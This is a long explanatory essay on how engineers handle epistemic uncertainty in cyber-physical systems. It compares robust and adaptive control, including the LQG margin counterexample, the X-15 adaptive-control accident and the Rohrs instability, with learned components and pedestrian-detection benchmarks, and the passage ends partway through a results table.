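# Learning-enabled components in cyber-physical systems: why design from analytical models struggles with epistemic uncertainty

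## Cyber-physical systems, kinds of uncertainty and learned components

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and acts on physical processes through feedback. Examples include driverless cars, aircraft autopilots, power grids and underwater robots. Engineers have traditionally designed this software from an analytical model, a set of equations that describes the machine and its surroundings and is based on physics and expert knowledge. For example, an engineer can use the equations to calculate how a car of a certain weight will respond to a certain turn of the wheel, then write the steering program to suit. This method works as far as the engineer knows the machine and its surroundings. Where that knowledge is lacking, engineers increasingly use a component trained on data, usually a neural network. It is much less clear how much of the missing knowledge the training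 supplies, and how anyone could show that the resulting machine is safe.

### One cycle of a driverless car

Suppose a driverless car is doing 50 km/h on a city street when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. In the sensing stage, the car's cameras, radar and wheel sensors produce images, distances and rotation speeds. The software needs a few facts that these readings don't give directly, such as the car's speed over the ground and the pedestrian's position. A state estimator estimates them by combining the new readings with a prediction from a fraction of a second earlier. It is often a Kalman filter, which weights each source according to how noisy the engineers believe it to be. Planning software then decides on an action (brake, stay in lane), and a controller calculates the brake pressure needed to bring the estimated speed down to the desired one. In the actuation stage,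 the brake pads press, the tyres grip or slip, and the car slows.

Then the sensors take new readings and the cycle repeats, many times a second. Engineers call this a closed loop, because each action changes what the sensors pick up next. The physical system being controlled is called the plant, which here is the car together with its contact with the road. If the car slows less than intended, the controller can brake harder on the next cycle. But a closed loop also passes errors along. Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* that a poor state estimate spoils the prediction, then the decision and finally the actuation.

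### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

When a radar measures the distance to a parked van, the result varies slightly from one reading to the next. Engineers treat this variation as random and call it aleatoric uncertainty. Taking a thousand readings shows how widely they vary but does not reduce the variation in later ones.

The road's friction coefficient, by contrast, is roughly the ratio between the grip a tyre can produce and the weight resting on it. It has a more or less definite value on this street this morning, but nobody has measured it. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and more information could reduce it. A car braking as hard as its tyres allow needs about v²/(2μg) metres to stop, where v is the speed in metres per second, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration of gravity. From 50 km/h, that is about 14 metres if μ is 0.7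 (as on dry asphalt), 25 metres at 0.4 and 98 metres at 0.1, which is closer to ice. The pedestrian is 30 metres away, so the car has room to brake to a stop in the first two cases but not the third.

In practice the two kinds of uncertainty mix. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) describes this, for structures as well as machines, as "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality". For example, wind on a building is random, but engineers estimate its long-run statistics from a limited historical record, so their description of the randomness is partly epistemic.

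### Three cases of not knowing

"Epistemic" covers situations that call for quite different remedies, and it helps to pull them apart.

The mildest kind of epistemic uncertainty is an unknown parameter. The equation is right, but the value of one of its parameters is unknown, such as the friction coefficient or the weight of a car with an unknown number of passengers. Engineers can usually put bounds on such a value. Robust control, a branch of control theory, uses these bounds to design for the whole range of values at once.

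A missing term is worse, because the equations leave out an effect altogether. Designers often do this on purpose. Khan and colleagues give the example of aerospace engineers who base a controller on linear equations that don't change with time, although the aircraft is highly nonlinear. Similarly, a simple car model might make the sideways force on a tyre proportional to its slip angle. This works in gentle bends but is wrong once the tyre starts to slide, and changing the coefficient can't fix it because the relationship is no longer linear.

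A system may also meet a situation its designers did not list. For example, a mattress may fall off the lorry in front of a car whose software has no variable for mattresses. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this "ontological" uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the variables, categories and class of model are adequate. Bounds are little help because there is no quantity to bound.

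A similar division already exists in the literature on self-adaptive software. *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxonomy that separates uncertainty about inputs and parameters, about the structure of the model, and about its context, meaning where the modeller set the boundary between the model and the rest of the world.

### Is the two-way split clean?

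Whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric probably depends on the model as much as on the world, as engineers have long said. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, argued that modellers call an uncertainty epistemic if they see a way to reduce it and aleatoric if they don't. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise notes that noise in one model can become structure in a richer one. For example, radar scatter is noise until someone models the guard-rail reflections that cause part of it.

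Two papers at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning went further in criticizing the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, listed seven schools of thought whose principles conflict. In their simplest example, a learner has narrowed an event's probability to either 0 or 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining candidates, but close to zero if it means the number of candidates left. They wrote with chatbots in mind, but the example does not depend on them. They also cite experiments on image classifiers in which estimates of the two supposedly separate quantities had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, attribute the confusion to researchers using only two terms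 to discuss the spread in the data, the accuracy of predictions and the part of uncertainty that more data would remove.

The result that matters most for machines on roads is a proof by Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. The standard way of measuring it splits the total, where Y is the outcome to predict, D the data so far and J some hidden fact about the world:

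H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, averaged here over possible data sets. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if J were known, and counts as aleatoric. The second is the information that J carries about Y, and counts as epistemic. Suppose J is the result of a hidden coin toss and the world has two regions. In region 0, where all the training data come from, outcomes are fair coin flips independent of J. In region 1, the outcome equals J. For a prediction in region 1, the aleatoric term is zero, because knowing J determines the outcome. The epistemic term is one bit, and it stays at one bit even after a million more samples from region 0, whereas a single observation in region 1 reduces it to zero.

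So the definition and the measure contradict each other, and whether data can reduce an uncertainty depends on where the data come from. The construction is extreme, since driving on dry roads presumably reveals something about wet ones. But Young also treats the case where a small fraction η of the samples comes from region 1, and the number of samples required then grows as 1/η. If one kilometre in 100,000 is icy, engineers would learn almost nothing about ice from 10,000 kilometres of ordinary driving, and far more from an afternoon on a frozen test track.

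Engineers still use the terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" because the distinction helps them decide where to spend money. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defended it for this practical reason, and Bickford Smith and colleagues, despite their criticism, grant that separating the sources of uncertainty helps in choosing which data to collect next. On this reading, calling uncertainty about the friction coefficient epistemic means that someone could measure the coefficient.

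### Learned components

*Assured Autonomy*, a research programme page from DARPA, the US military's research agency, defines a learning-enabled component as one whose behaviour depends on "background knowledge" that it acquires and updates through a "learning process". In a cyber-physical system, this is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, or a "learned component" for short. Most learned components are neural networks, which are functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers that a training program tunes until the outputs are good enough. Most are trained in one of two ways.

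In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer, such as an image with the label "pedestrian". The training program adjusts the network's numbers to reduce the error on these examples, in the hope that the network will also do well on new ones. In *Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components*, Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues (2019) trained a network this way to steer a simulated underwater vehicle along a pipeline. A conventional planning algorithm that could read the pipe's true position from the simulator supplied the headings for the training examples. The network had to produce similar headings from camera images alone.

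In reinforcement learning, a program learns without being given the correct actions. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. It learns a policy, a rule that maps each observed state to an action. Hartsell and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a one-tenth-scale car to learn how to blend the commands of two controllers, with a reward computed from the car's speed and its distance from the centre of the track.

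Neither method produces a component that works well everywhere, so engineers specify the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as the roads, weather and speeds. These conditions are called the operational design domain. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains the idea using the standard levels of driving automation. A Level 4 car drives itself within predefined limits, for example on dry freeways by day, while a Level 5 car would have to cope with any conditions.

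A design domain is described in words and a training set is a finite set of recordings, so the two may not match. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it meets in use. Such a shift could easily arise for the pipeline vehicle. Hartsell and colleagues varied the layout of the pipe and added noise to the vehicle's path so that the data would include recoveries from bad positions, but the seabed was always flat, the water clear, and the pipe the same size and colour. Murky water would be a shift, and a single murky image would be an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training set. As the National Academies committee notes, any two camera images are far apart when compared pixel by pixel, so nobody has a precise definition of which inputs a training set covers. Runtime monitors, programs that check during operation whether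 a component's output can be relied on, have to work without one.

### The 2019 claim

Hartsell and colleagues at Vanderbilt University also gave a reason for using learned components. They wrote that earlier design tools assumed conventional components built on an analytical understanding of the domain, and that such techniques "do not account for epistemic uncertainties" in the models of the physical parts and their environments. They called data-driven techniques, including machine learning, "a promising approach" to compensating for this. In their conclusion, they made the weaker claim that conventional components are "often insufficient" because of epistemic uncertainty.

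The claim that conventional techniques take no account of epistemic uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the existence of robust control. The weaker claim, that they often fall short, is plausible, but the paper does not test it. Its purpose was to present a software toolchain for building learned components and assembling safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe). It does not report a comparison of learned and conventional components on equal terms, and the pipeline example could not have provided one because the conventional planner knew where the pipe was.

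The same group gave a somewhat different reason later that year. According to an abstract posted by Vanderbilt University, design from domain knowledge and analytical models is "often impractical" for perception, for planning in uncertain environments and for control with ill-defined objectives. The problem here is that these tasks are hard to describe mathematically. For example, people know what a pedestrian looks like but can't put it into equations. A neural network may be suitable for such tasks even if it doesn't help with an unmeasured friction coefficient.

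Hartsell and colleagues called it a "fundamental problem" that the training set is finite and may miss situations that arise in operation. In those situations, the component may give a wrong output without the rest of the system detecting it. The promise of learned components is therefore uneven across the three cases of not knowing. Data can determine an unknown parameter and, under the conditions in which they were collected, substitute for a missing term. For a situation nobody listed, a network has no obvious advantage unless the situation happened to be in the training data.

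DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded the work as part of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. The agency was recruiting researchers by August 2017, when Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017) covered the launch. DARPA was mostly worried about the learned components themselves. It described current machine-learning techniques as "inherently unpredictable" and said they lacked the mathematics to guarantee correctness. It wanted "continual assurance", in which engineers would make a provisional safety case at design time, then keep checking and updating it while the system ran.

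### What 186 studies report

The November 2026 survey by Khan and colleagues gives some idea of what researchers have worked on since. They retrieved 2,960 records from three databases. An automatic filter removed most of these, keeping only records from 2015 to 2026 in selected journals and conferences. They read the remaining records and kept 163 studies, then added 23 more by following citations, for a total of 186. They sorted the studies into 16 categories of uncertainty, and a study could fall into several.

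The most common category, with 89 studies, was uncertainty about safety and specifications, meaning doubt about whether a system meets its requirements when the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous. Environmental uncertainty and model uncertainty (the epistemic kind) each appeared in 53 studies, and aleatoric uncertainty and uncertainty about the plant's dynamics each appeared in 48. Data problems, including distribution shift, appeared in 24. Uncertainty about which operating scenarios to consider, the category closest to the situation nobody listed, appeared in 12, the fewest of any category.

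The most common remedies were optimisation and resource management (72 studies), simulation and digital twins, which are software replicas of a particular machine (58), and security measures (43). The survey's abstract instead lists runtime monitoring (37), robust and adaptive control (37) and probabilistic reasoning (40) as the leading remedies. The studies on robust and adaptive control are also slight evidence against the blunter version of the 2019 claim, since many of them used conventional methods to deal with imperfect models.

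The numbers measure research attention in only one part of the field. Khan and colleagues deliberately favoured software-engineering venues, and their list leaves out the main control-theory journals and machine-learning conferences. Two journals supplied 103 of the 186 studies. A single author did the initial coding for each research question, often from the abstract alone, although the whole team later checked the categories. A problem with a low count may still be serious. Khan and colleagues warn that distribution shift and the step from simulation to the real world get little coverage but could matter a great deal in deployment, and that the proposed remedies tend to be as vague as "expand testing".

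## Designing a controller from equations when the system is not fully known

Control engineers have never had complete knowledge of their machines, and much of control theory since the 1970s deals with how to design controllers without it. These methods all start with an equation for the plant, but differ in how they handle the parts of the equation that nobody has measured.

### From measurements to a control law

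In its general form the equation is

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), θ) + w(k)

where k counts the cycles of the loop. The state x(k) holds quantities such as speed and position, u(k) is the command that the software sends to the actuators, and θ stands for constants of the machine and its surroundings, such as mass or road friction. The function f comes from physics. The last term, w(k), covers disturbances such as gusts of wind. An engineer who writes this down has already sorted the uncertainty, with the random part in w and the lack of knowledge in θ. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) treats doubt about a model's parameters and dynamics as a staple of the field and classes it as epistemic.

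Speed control is a simple example. Let x be a car's speed minus its target speed, u the speed change that the software orders in one cycle, and θ the ratio of the delivered change to the ordered change. Then f is x + θu. To identify θ, the engineer drives the car on a test track, records the ordered and delivered speed changes, and picks the value that minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors.

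Gusts also affect the recorded speeds, so the recordings can only narrow θ to a range. If the software orders a reduction of 1 m/s, the car slows by 0.9 m/s, and no gust changes its speed by more than 0.1 m/s per cycle, then θ lies between 0.8 and 1.0. Engineers call such a range an uncertainty set and write it Θ. Suppose Θ runs from 0.5 to 2 for a whole fleet with different loads and worn brakes.

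The simplest control law makes the correction proportional to the error, u = −Kx. Each cycle then multiplies the error by 1 − θK, so the error shrinks toward zero as long as θK is between 0 and 2. If θK is above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

Finally, the engineer checks the margins, which measure how far the real loop can depart from the model before it becomes unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's response can grow. For the speed controller with θ = 1 and K = 0.5, it is 4, because the loop becomes unstable when θK rises from 0.5 to 2. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees of an oscillation cycle.

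### Optimal for the model, with no margin

A control law needs that check even if it is provably optimal. In the 1970s the standard optimal design was the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator. It assumes a linear plant with exactly known constants and Gaussian noise, and it minimises the average of squared errors and squared commands. A Kalman filter estimates the state, and a feedback law acts on the estimate.

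Theorists had already proved that the optimal feedback law has generous stability margins when sensors measure the whole state. The loop then stays stable if the actuators deliver anything more than half of the modelled effect, or if the extra lag stays below 60 degrees. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margins are guaranteed once the Kalman filter is in the loop.

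The proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Doyle multiplied the actuator's effect by a factor m while the filter went on assuming that m = 1. The loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(ab), with a = 2 + √(4 + q) and b = 2 + √(4 + σ)

where q is the penalty on errors and σ the assumed strength of the random disturbance. If both are 60, then a and b are both 10, and an actuator more than 1 per cent stronger than the model makes the loop unstable. Larger values of q and σ bring the limit as close to 1 as one likes. Awkwardly, designers at the time often raised these same two numbers in the belief that it made a design less sensitive to errors in the model.

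The example is a worst case, and many LQG designs have decent margins. Doyle concluded only that designers have to test the margins of each design. But the example shows that handling aleatoric uncertainty well does not by itself protect against epistemic uncertainty. The LQG regulator is optimal for noise with known statistics, but its design assumes that θ is correct.

### Designing for the worst case

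Robust control puts the doubt about θ into the design problem itself. The engineer declares a set Θ of possible parameters and a set W of possible disturbances, then looks for the control law κ whose worst cost J over those sets is smallest:

min over κ of [ max over θ ∈ Θ, w ∈ W of J(κ, θ, w) ]

For the speed controller with θ between 0.5 and 2, the best constant is K = 0.8. The factor 1 − θK then ranges from 0.6 to −0.6, so the error shrinks by at least 40 per cent per cycle for every car in the fleet. An engineer who knew a car's θ exactly could set K = 1/θ and remove the error in one cycle. The robust controller is slower on almost every car because its single value of K has to be safe for all of them.

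The guarantee depends on the form of the equation as well as on the range. Suppose the brakes respond one cycle late, an effect that f leaves out. The loop is then stable only while θK is below 1. With K = 0.8 it is unstable for every θ above 1.25, which is half of the range the engineer designed for. Widening Θ would not have revealed the problem, because the mistake is in f. An engineer who had thought of the delay would have included it in f and chosen K = 0.32, and the error would then have shrunk by at least 20 per cent per cycle in the long run, despite the delay.

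Robust control can handle some missing terms. The engineer sets a bound on how far the true response can differ from the model's, for example 20 per cent for slow commands and 200 per cent for fast ones, without having to identify the cause. A controller that is stable for every plant within those bounds is also stable with a short unmodelled delay, provided the delay's effect fits within them. The engineer still has to choose the bounds, and wide bounds force a controller that responds slowly.

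### What it costs not to know the friction

Braking shows the same cost in units that a passenger would notice. Suppose a car's sensors detect an obstacle 50 metres ahead and half a second passes before the brakes act. To stop in time, the car must keep its speed v low enough that

v²/(2μg) + 0.5v ≤ 50

The first term is the braking distance. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed for each value of the friction coefficient μ.

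| Lowest friction the design allows for | Highest safe speed | Time for 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24.4 m/s (88 km/h) | 6.8 min |
| 0.6 | 21.5 m/s (77 km/h) | 7.8 min |
| 0.4 | 17.9 m/s (65 km/h) | 9.3 min |
| 0.2 | 13.1 m/s (47 km/h) | 12.8 min |
| 0.1 | 9.4 m/s (34 km/h) | 17.7 min |

If the engineer knows only that μ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, a robust design has to use 13.1 m/s everywhere, including on dry roads that would allow 24.4 m/s. On those roads, the 11.3 m/s difference is due entirely to not knowing μ.

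A sensor that establishes that μ is at least 0.6 raises the safe speed to 21.5 m/s, recovering about three quarters of the speed lost by designing for the worst case. The sensor gains nothing on a road where μ is 0.2, so its value depends on how often roads are better than the worst case. The measured value also has to hold for the next 50 metres, which is doubtful if the car is approaching a shaded bridge.

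The design fails if the declared range is wrong. On ice with μ = 0.1, a car doing 13.1 m/s needs about 93 metres to stop and reaches the obstacle at roughly 33 km/h. The calculation was correct for every friction value in the declared range, but the value for this road was outside it. This mistake is realistic because, as Khan and colleagues note, developers of autonomous vehicles may model road conditions with idealised friction values.

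### Putting probabilities on the road

A designer may find designing for the worst case too restrictive and assign probabilities to θ instead. For the car, the designer then chooses the highest speed at which the probability of failing to stop within 50 metres stays below some tolerance ε. Suppose the designer believes that μ is 0.8 with 98 per cent probability, 0.4 with 1.9 per cent and 0.2 with 0.1 per cent. The car may drive at 17.9 m/s if ε is 1 per cent, but the limit returns to 13.1 m/s if ε is 0.01 per cent.

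This is a sensible compromise when the probabilities come from good records. But the probabilities for slippery roads matter most and are the least reliable, because those roads are rare and there is little data on them. If the true frequency of μ = 0.2 is 2 per cent, a car at 17.9 m/s fails twenty times as often as the engineer calculated.

Averaging also hides how failures cluster, because the friction coefficient does not vary independently from one emergency stop to the next. On a freezing morning, nearly all emergency stops happen on ice. A failure rate of one stop in 1,000 might therefore mean no failures for almost three years, followed by a day on which every emergency stop fails. Treating a fixed but unknown quantity as random gives the right long-run average but can badly misrepresent the risk on a given day.

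### Estimating while running

Adaptive control is meant to avoid both the slow worst-case design and the guesswork about probabilities. The controller estimates θ during operation and adjusts itself. For example, the speed controller could divide each change in speed by the change it commanded, average these ratios over recent cycles, and set K to the inverse of the average.

This works while the orders are large. Once the car reaches its target speed, the orders are close to zero and the data mostly reflect gusts. Better control therefore produces data with less information about θ. Friction is even harder to estimate, because gentle braking, at a tenth of g, shows mainly that μ is at least 0.1. To show more, the car would have to brake much harder than the traffic requires. Reliable estimates need inputs varied enough to reveal all the parameters, a condition control theorists call persistent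 excitation.

### The X-15

The most famous early test of adaptive control took place on the X-15, a rocket aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. Its control surfaces had almost no effect in the near-vacuum at the top of a flight and a strong effect on the way down. No fixed gain could be ideal for both, so one of the three aircraft carried an adaptive control system, the MH-96.

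NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a controller that raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability. It then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset amplitude. The designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data because the oscillation showed how strongly the aircraft was responding.

This mostly succeeded. Over 65 flights, the aircraft responded to the pilot in nearly the same way at essentially all aerodynamic flight conditions. In simulation, engineers also altered the aircraft until nobody could fly it without assistance, and it still handled acceptably with the adaptive system. NASA's staff judged the adaptive aircraft better than the two fixed-gain aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere. In the other phases, pilots rated the fixed-gain aircraft about as highly.

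The weak point was a limit on how fast the control surfaces could move, 26 degrees per second. When a command required faster movement, the surface lagged behind it, and higher gain made the lag worse. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Large, slow signals had saturated the electronics and masked the small oscillation that the system relied on, so the system raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so saturation in one left no capacity to control the other.

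On 15 November 1967, a minute after launch and at about 27 km, arcing in the motor of a wing-tip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The pilot, Michael Adams, drifted off heading near the top of the climb and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. The aircraft came out of the spin at 36 km. According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, the MH-96 then began an oscillation that kept it from reducing the pitch gain as the air thickened. The aircraft broke up at more than 15 g, and Adams was killed.

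Investigators have disagreed about the causes. According to the biography's summary, the accident board attributed the loss of heading to distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo, and the break-up to the adaptive system. NASA reopened the case decades later in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014). In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, three of the investigators, Barshi, Statler and Orr, concluded that the electrical fault started the accident and found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the boost or the experimental manoeuvres. They also thought the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it when the signs of malfunction were clear.

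Barshi and colleagues agree with the board that the adaptive system drove the control surfaces into a rapid oscillation and that the resulting loads destroyed the aircraft. They add that Adams would probably have prevented the break-up if he had switched the system off when he took manual control.

Engineers had already seen the rate limit cause trouble on the ground simulator before the first flight, and Barshi and colleagues list oscillation near maximum gain as a known tendency. But the adaptation rule did not account for the rate limit. It used the amplitude of a small oscillation to measure how close the loop was to instability, which works only while the surfaces and electronics can keep up.

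### Stability proofs with a missing term

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) recounts how "sobering lessons" about trading stability for performance led researchers to seek adaptive controllers with stability proofs. Several such proofs existed by 1980. They covered plants with unknown constants but assumed that the engineer knew the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of integrations between the command and the output.

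No real machine satisfies that assumption exactly, because structures flex and actuators lag. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what happens when it fails. The controller's model was a first-order plant that settles in a few seconds. The simulated plant also had a fast, heavily damped response that dies out in a fraction of a second:

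2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

Here s is the variable of the Laplace transform, which turns differential equations into algebraic ones. The first factor is the modelled part of the plant, and the second is the part the model omits. The controller adjusted two gains, one on the target and one on the measured output. The loop was stable when both gains were held at their starting values.

With adaptation switched on, Rohrs and colleagues held the target constant and added a small sine wave to the output, such as electrical hum might produce. The output seemed to settle, but the feedback gain rose slowly for several hundred seconds until the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance with the target at zero also made the loop unstable, but later.

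The adjustment rule causes this because it multiplies the tracking error by the measured output and integrates the product. The disturbance appears in both, and a sine wave multiplied by itself has a positive average, so the integral keeps growing and raises the feedback gain. The controller's model is a first-order plant, which stays stable however large the gain becomes. With the fast response included, the loop becomes unstable when the gain passes about 17, or 26 times its starting value of 0.65. Reducing the disturbance only delays the instability. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size, so halving the disturbance makes it take four times as long.

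Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should consider these algorithms only where they can guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable. Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, disputed the explanation in a commentary printed with the paper. A constant target contains only enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so the pair could drift along a line of values that fit the data equally well. Åström gave the rule "don't fit a model to bad data" and proposed either supplying a target that varies slowly and strongly enough, or monitoring the excitation and stopping adaptation when it is poor.

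In practice, the two diagnoses lead to similar precautions. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that excitation can help but saw a delicate trade-off, because the signals that reveal the parameters can also excite the fast response. In a driverless car, excitation would mean regularly braking harder than the passengers would like.

Progress on the general problem was slow. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, a later thesis, describes practically meaningful stability margins for adaptive systems as a long-standing open problem. Its proposed solution covers linear plants whose full state can be measured.

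### Where equations are enough

Control engineers could fairly object that these cases are the failures, and that their methods work well in a huge number of machines. Feedback can tolerate large modelling errors. The speed controller with K = 1 is stable for any θ between 0 and 2, so a model that is wrong by 50 per cent in either direction is good enough. A thermostat or an altitude hold needs little more than that.

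Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains why traditional control suits design from equations. Engineers typically know the plant model, and manufacturing tolerances bound many of the unknown parameters. Limits on physical variables bound the environment, and people interact with the system through a fixed list of commands. The control law acts over short times, so it doesn't have to predict far ahead.

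Pinto cites a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of losing control of a commercial aircraft as evidence of what such engineering can achieve. That estimate is probably too low. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so it would mean roughly one such accident a decade, but two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019 after control software acted on faulty sensor readings. Flying is still extremely safe. Pinto adds that such reliability is expensive. The Boeing 777's designers, for example, used different processors and compilers for its primary flight controls to avoid a shared fault.

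Work on adaptive control continued after the X-15. NASA designed an adaptive system for its Space Launch System rocket that supplements a conventional fixed-gain controller. The adaptive system raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its commanded attitude and lowers it when unwanted frequencies appear. NASA (2015) describes the algorithm as simple and predictable, with direct ties to classical stability margins. In 2013, NASA tested it on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's flight.

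The same article includes an argument for pencil-and-paper analysis. Jeb Orr, one of the engineers who re-examined the X-15 accident, explained its fatal oscillation with describing functions, an early twentieth-century technique for predicting when nonlinear loops oscillate. Orr said that designers who relied only on simulation "may not have found this case". An equation can sometimes cover a whole range of cases at once, including ones that nobody chose to simulate.

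### The 2019 claim, as it concerns control

Robust and adaptive control account for epistemic uncertainty, so Hartsell and colleagues are wrong about control when they claim that conventional techniques do not. Their claim does fit the LQG regulator, whose weakness Doyle had exposed four decades earlier. They make the claim after describing OpenMETA, an earlier suite of design tools, and may have meant it only for the components those tools supported.

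The claim holds in a narrower form, because conventional control accounts for epistemic uncertainty only within a set that someone could write down, whether as a range for μ, a probability distribution or a bound on the error at each frequency. The one-cycle delay, the icy road and Rohrs's fast response all lay outside the sets assumed in their designs. But engineers could have described each of them in advance, and a better equation or a wider range would have dealt with it. For failures of this kind, a few hours of measurements are the obvious alternative to a learned component.

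Analytical design has a more serious problem when nobody knows how to define the uncertainty set. In *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, Rueß (2022) observes that current safety engineering covers deterministic systems in well-defined operating contexts, usually with a human operator to fall back on. A driverless car must do that operator's work, including recognising what is on the road. An engineer can bound the friction coefficient with 0.2 ≤ μ ≤ 0.8, but there is no comparable inequality for the set of camera images that contain a pedestrian.

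## Perceiving the surroundings with hand-written rules or learned models

Physics handles half of this problem very well. If an engineer knows the shape, position, surface and lighting of everything in a street, a graphics program can calculate the image a camera will record. In the simplest model, the pinhole camera, an object of height H at distance d has an image height of

h ≈ Hf/d

where f is the focal length in pixels. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection*, filmed traffic with a camera whose f was about 1,000, so a 1.8-metre adult 30 metres ahead would be 60 pixels tall.

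A driverless car has to work backwards from the 60 pixels to the object that caused them. A 1.2-metre child at 20 metres and a 0.9-metre photograph of a person on an advertisement at 15 metres also span 60 pixels. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car needs 25 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it can stop in time for the adult but not for the child. A second camera or a laser rangefinder can measure the distance but can't determine whether the object is a person.

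A hand-written rule for detecting pedestrians would have to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. A box 60 pixels high and 25 wide contains 4,500 colour values, and the definition would have to cover people with umbrellas, people in wheelchairs and people half hidden behind vans. Even the definition in words is unsettled. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) contrasts a dictionary's "person who is walking" with data sets that also count riders and people standing still. Dollár's team labelled a person in an enclosed walkway above the street as a pedestrian, and used a separate label, "Person?", for about 110 doubtful cases.

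In practice, though, people agree on which figures in an image are pedestrians. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) had two annotators mark the pedestrians in the same few hundred street images, and their answers differed by a single box. Supervised learning needs only such answers, so nobody has to write down the rule behind them.

### Writing down as much of the rule as possible

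Hand-written rules work best for lane markings. A marking is a bright strip of known width on a nearly flat road, so a program can search for a dark-to-bright edge with a bright-to-dark edge close beside it, then fit a straight line or gentle curve through the points it finds. These rules form an analytical model with parameters such as lane width and curvature. The model fails when snow covers the paint or a wet tar seam shines like a marking.

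Pedestrians have no such simple geometry, so engineers wrote features instead. A feature is a quantity calculated from the pixels that should differ between people and background. The best known is the histogram of oriented gradients, from 2005. The program measures how sharply and in which direction brightness changes at each pixel. It divides a window of the image into small cells and counts the edge directions in each. The counts preserve a person's outline and discard most of the effect of clothing and daylight. A classifier multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The program slides the window across the image and repeats this at several image sizes. Where detections overlap, it keeps the one with the highest score.

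Engineers wrote the features by hand, but even then the classifier's weights came from labelled examples, so "hand-written" is a slight exaggeration. The engineers arrived at the features mostly through what *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?* (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014) calls "extensive trial and error".

They also added rules about where pedestrians can be. People stand on the ground, so from a car they appear in a narrow horizontal band of the image. Dollár and colleagues checked how much searching only this band would help a gradient-based detector. About half of its detections, right and wrong, already fell in the band, so the rule would speed up the search considerably but remove only some of the false alarms. Rules that use the window's surroundings did somewhat better. Omran and colleagues found that they cut the miss rate by three to seven percentage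 points.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the errors of Checkerboards, the best detector of this type, by hand. At a setting of one false alarm per ten images, it made 402 false alarms and missed 148 pedestrians. The false alarms on background were mainly vertical structures, tree leaves and traffic lights, roughly as expected from features that describe outlines.

### Twenty years of results on one benchmark

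Researchers have tested both approaches on the Caltech pedestrian benchmark, which Dollár and colleagues recorded from a car in Los Angeles and introduced in 2009. The usual score is the log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the share of pedestrians missed at nine settings, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. The standard "reasonable" subset contains pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and no more than 35 per cent hidden.

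The figures below come from Omran and colleagues, from the survey *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* by Cao, Pang and colleagues (2020), and from OpenCodePapers' leaderboard *pedestrian detection on caltech*. A "heavily hidden" pedestrian is 35 to 80 per cent hidden.

| Detector | Year | Features | Miss rate, reasonable | Miss rate, heavily hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
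| Viola-Jones | 2003 | hand-written | 95% | – |
| ChnFtrs | 2009 | hand-written | 56.3% | – |
| ACF | 2014 | hand-written | 44.2% | 90.2% |
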